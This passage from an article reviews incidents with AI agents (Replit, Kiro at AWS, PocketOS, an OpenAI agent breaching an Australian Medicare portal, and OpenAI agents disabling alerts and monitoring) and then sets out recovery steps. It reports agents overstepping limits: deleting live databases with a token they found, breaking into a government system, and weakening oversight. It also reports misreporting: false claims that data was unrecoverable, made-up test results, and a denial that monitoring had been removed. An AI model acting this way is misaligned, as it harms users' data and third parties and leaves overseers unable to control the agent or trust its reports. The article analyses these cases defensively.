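The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone, and he seems to have believed it at first. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to restore an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin eventually tried this against the agent's advice and got his data back, as Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts.

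The freeze was only an instruction. A database account that couldn't change live data would have enforced it. Lemkin could also have read the guide instead of relying on the agent, and found out sooner that his data was recoverable. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

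### Kiro and the AWS outage

Some facts of the next case are disputed. According to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder reports that the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter, and that several employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool.

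Amazon acknowledges the interruption but blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and calls the report of a second event entirely false. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

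The two accounts of the first outage are mostly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive way to solve a problem and a badly configured role can let it go ahead. Amazon's explanation suggests that the engineers thought the access was narrower than it was, though it doesn't describe what they believed. The outage revealed the mistake. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which would have given a second person a chance to notice the problem with the role before the outage.

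### PocketOS loses its backups too

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent decided that deleting a storage volume would help fix an unrelated problem. It found an access token on the computer and used it to delete the volume that held the live database, which Crane said took nine seconds.

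Crane thought he had recent backups, but he hadn't known they were in the same volume as the live data, so they disappeared too. Information Age quotes him as saying that the newest backup he could recover was three months old and that every reservation made since then was gone. When he asked the agent what had happened, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken.

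Crane turned out to be wrong about the data. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but the way the agent had deleted the volume made backups look unavailable on Crane's screen. Before the recovery, PocketOS had been rebuilding what it could by hand.

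Railway accepts part of the blame. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make it obvious which kind of token to choose. Users could undo deletions made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but deletions made by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Crane, too, emphasized the permissions and the backup design more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

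A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it harmless. Watching the agent probably wouldn't have helped, since nine seconds is barely enough time to read a command and work out what it does.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in this case to research medical spending rather than write code, and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament.

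Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI evidently didn't know. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

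OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

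Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites could have prevented the breach. The evidence OpenAI later found had been in the logs from the first day, but nobody had looked for weeks. An automatic check after each run for attempts to bypass access controls could have exposed the breach in June.

### Two agents that weakened monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. Both happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

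In the first case, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had applied an earlier instruction, given for a different step, to the alerts as well. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent migrating a program removed the program's monitoring to make the result match another version. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitoring.

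ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

This incident damaged oversight because the security team would have had no automatic warning of a problem while the alerts were off, and a user who believed the second agent's denial would have thought the program was still monitored. The diff would have disproved the denial by showing the removal. As with other risky changes, the safest limit is to give the agent an account that can't alter monitoring. Otherwise, a person should have to approve any change to it.

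### What failed in each case

| Case | Agents involved | Awareness | Permission | Testing or review | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | One of several he was using | Forgot where the code was | – | – | Code only in a temporary folder, but logs survived |
| Replit | One | False report that recovery was impossible | Could change live data during a freeze | Made-up test results | Worked once Lemkin tried it |
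| Kiro | One, as reported | Unclear | Role gave too much access | Peer review not mandatory | – |
| PocketOS | One | Founder didn't know where the backups were | Token gave access to the whole account | – | In the same volume as the live data |
| Medicare | One, among a huge number of runs | Nobody noticed for weeks | Could reach outside systems | – | – |
| OpenAI alerts | One | Security team lost its alerts | Could turn off alerts | – | – |
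| OpenAI monitor | One | Agent denied the removal | Could remove monitoring | – | – |

The failure involved permissions in every case except Willison's. His is also the only case in the table in which a developer lost track while running several agents, and it ended well. A task board would have helped him, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent at PocketOS. Parallel sessions can still make permission failures more likely, because ten agents that can read the same powerful token have ten times as many opportunities to misuse it as one agent.

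Poor awareness mostly made the damage last longer. Lemkin could have restored his data sooner if he had known a rollback was possible, and OpenAI could have warned Australia in June. Awareness also includes knowing the systems around the agents, because Crane could have known exactly what his agent was doing and still been wrong about his backups.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

Calculating how often agents cause serious damage requires a count of all the incidents and a count of all the sessions in which one could have happened. Published cases provide neither. Suppose ten deletions reach the news in a year. If those are the only ones in a billion sessions, the rate is one in 100 million. If only one deletion in a thousand becomes public and there were 10 million sessions, the rate is one in a thousand.

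A case is more likely to become public if the damage is large or the person has an audience. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on social media, and Willison has a widely read blog. A developer who loses a feature and finds it again usually tells nobody. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme in September 2026 with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The reports are examples, so their number doesn't show how often such behaviour occurred.

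Even a company's internal records may not settle what part AI played. Fortune (2026) describes press reports that Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Responding to coverage of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI hadn't caused it.

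Incident databases can also preserve an early version of events. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered everything. Anyone using such summaries to count cases of permanent loss would wrongly include this one.

Collections of incidents are more useful for finding causes than for measuring how often accidents happen. For example, in some reports of mishandled files, users had turned on automatic approval. These reports show how such accidents can happen, but we can't tell from them whether automatic approval made accidents more likely, because we don't know how many people used it without trouble. People also delete databases without AI, and none of these sources compares how often that happens with and without it.

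### How to recover

Suppose a developer returns after a weekend to six agent sessions. Two report that they have finished, one has crashed, and the support portal is missing some of its tickets. Nobody has tested a recovery procedure for this, but the cases support the following order of steps.

1. **Stop the sessions.** She should pause any orchestrator first, because it may restart the agents she stops. If an agent has used a password or token it shouldn't have, she should withdraw it, since another session may find it too. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it. She should only stop the sessions at this stage, because deleting them can also delete their worktrees.

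2. **Preserve the logs and unfinished work.** She should copy the session logs, the command output and any uncommitted files to a separate place. This has to happen before any restore. The Replit guide that The Stack quotes warns that a rollback discards later edits, database changes and the AI's conversation context. If she rolls back first, she may get the tickets back but lose the record of what happened to them.

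3. **Compare the reports with the branches and outside systems.** These commands cover most places where Git might hold the work:

```text
git worktree list                        working copies
git branch --all --sort=-committerdate   branches, newest first
git stash list                           changes set aside
git reflog                               recent commits, even if

no branch has them
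```

None of them would have found Willison's prototype in `/tmp`, so she should also search the session logs for the folders each agent used. Outside Git, she needs to count the tickets in the database, check which commit the server is running, and confirm that monitoring still works. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository and the one that mistook an old server version for a new one both reported success.

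An agent's explanation of its own mistake is another report that needs checking. The PocketOS agent's account of the deletion may be correct, but the hosting company's request log is better evidence of what the agent did. If the damage affects another organisation, the supervisor should contact a named person there, through a channel that someone monitors, before she finishes investigating.

4. **Restore.** Before deciding that data is gone, she should read the provider's documentation and ask its support staff. Lemkin and Crane both believed for a time that they had lost data that was recoverable. It is safer to restore into a separate database and compare it with the live one, because the live one may contain new tickets from the weekend that the backup lacks.

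5. **Resume.** She should first fix whatever allowed the damage, for example by replacing the token with one that works only on a test database. Each task then needs a new handoff record based on what she has verified, since an old conversation may still contain the agent's claim that everything worked. Restarting one session at a time lets her check that the new limit holds before five more agents depend on it.
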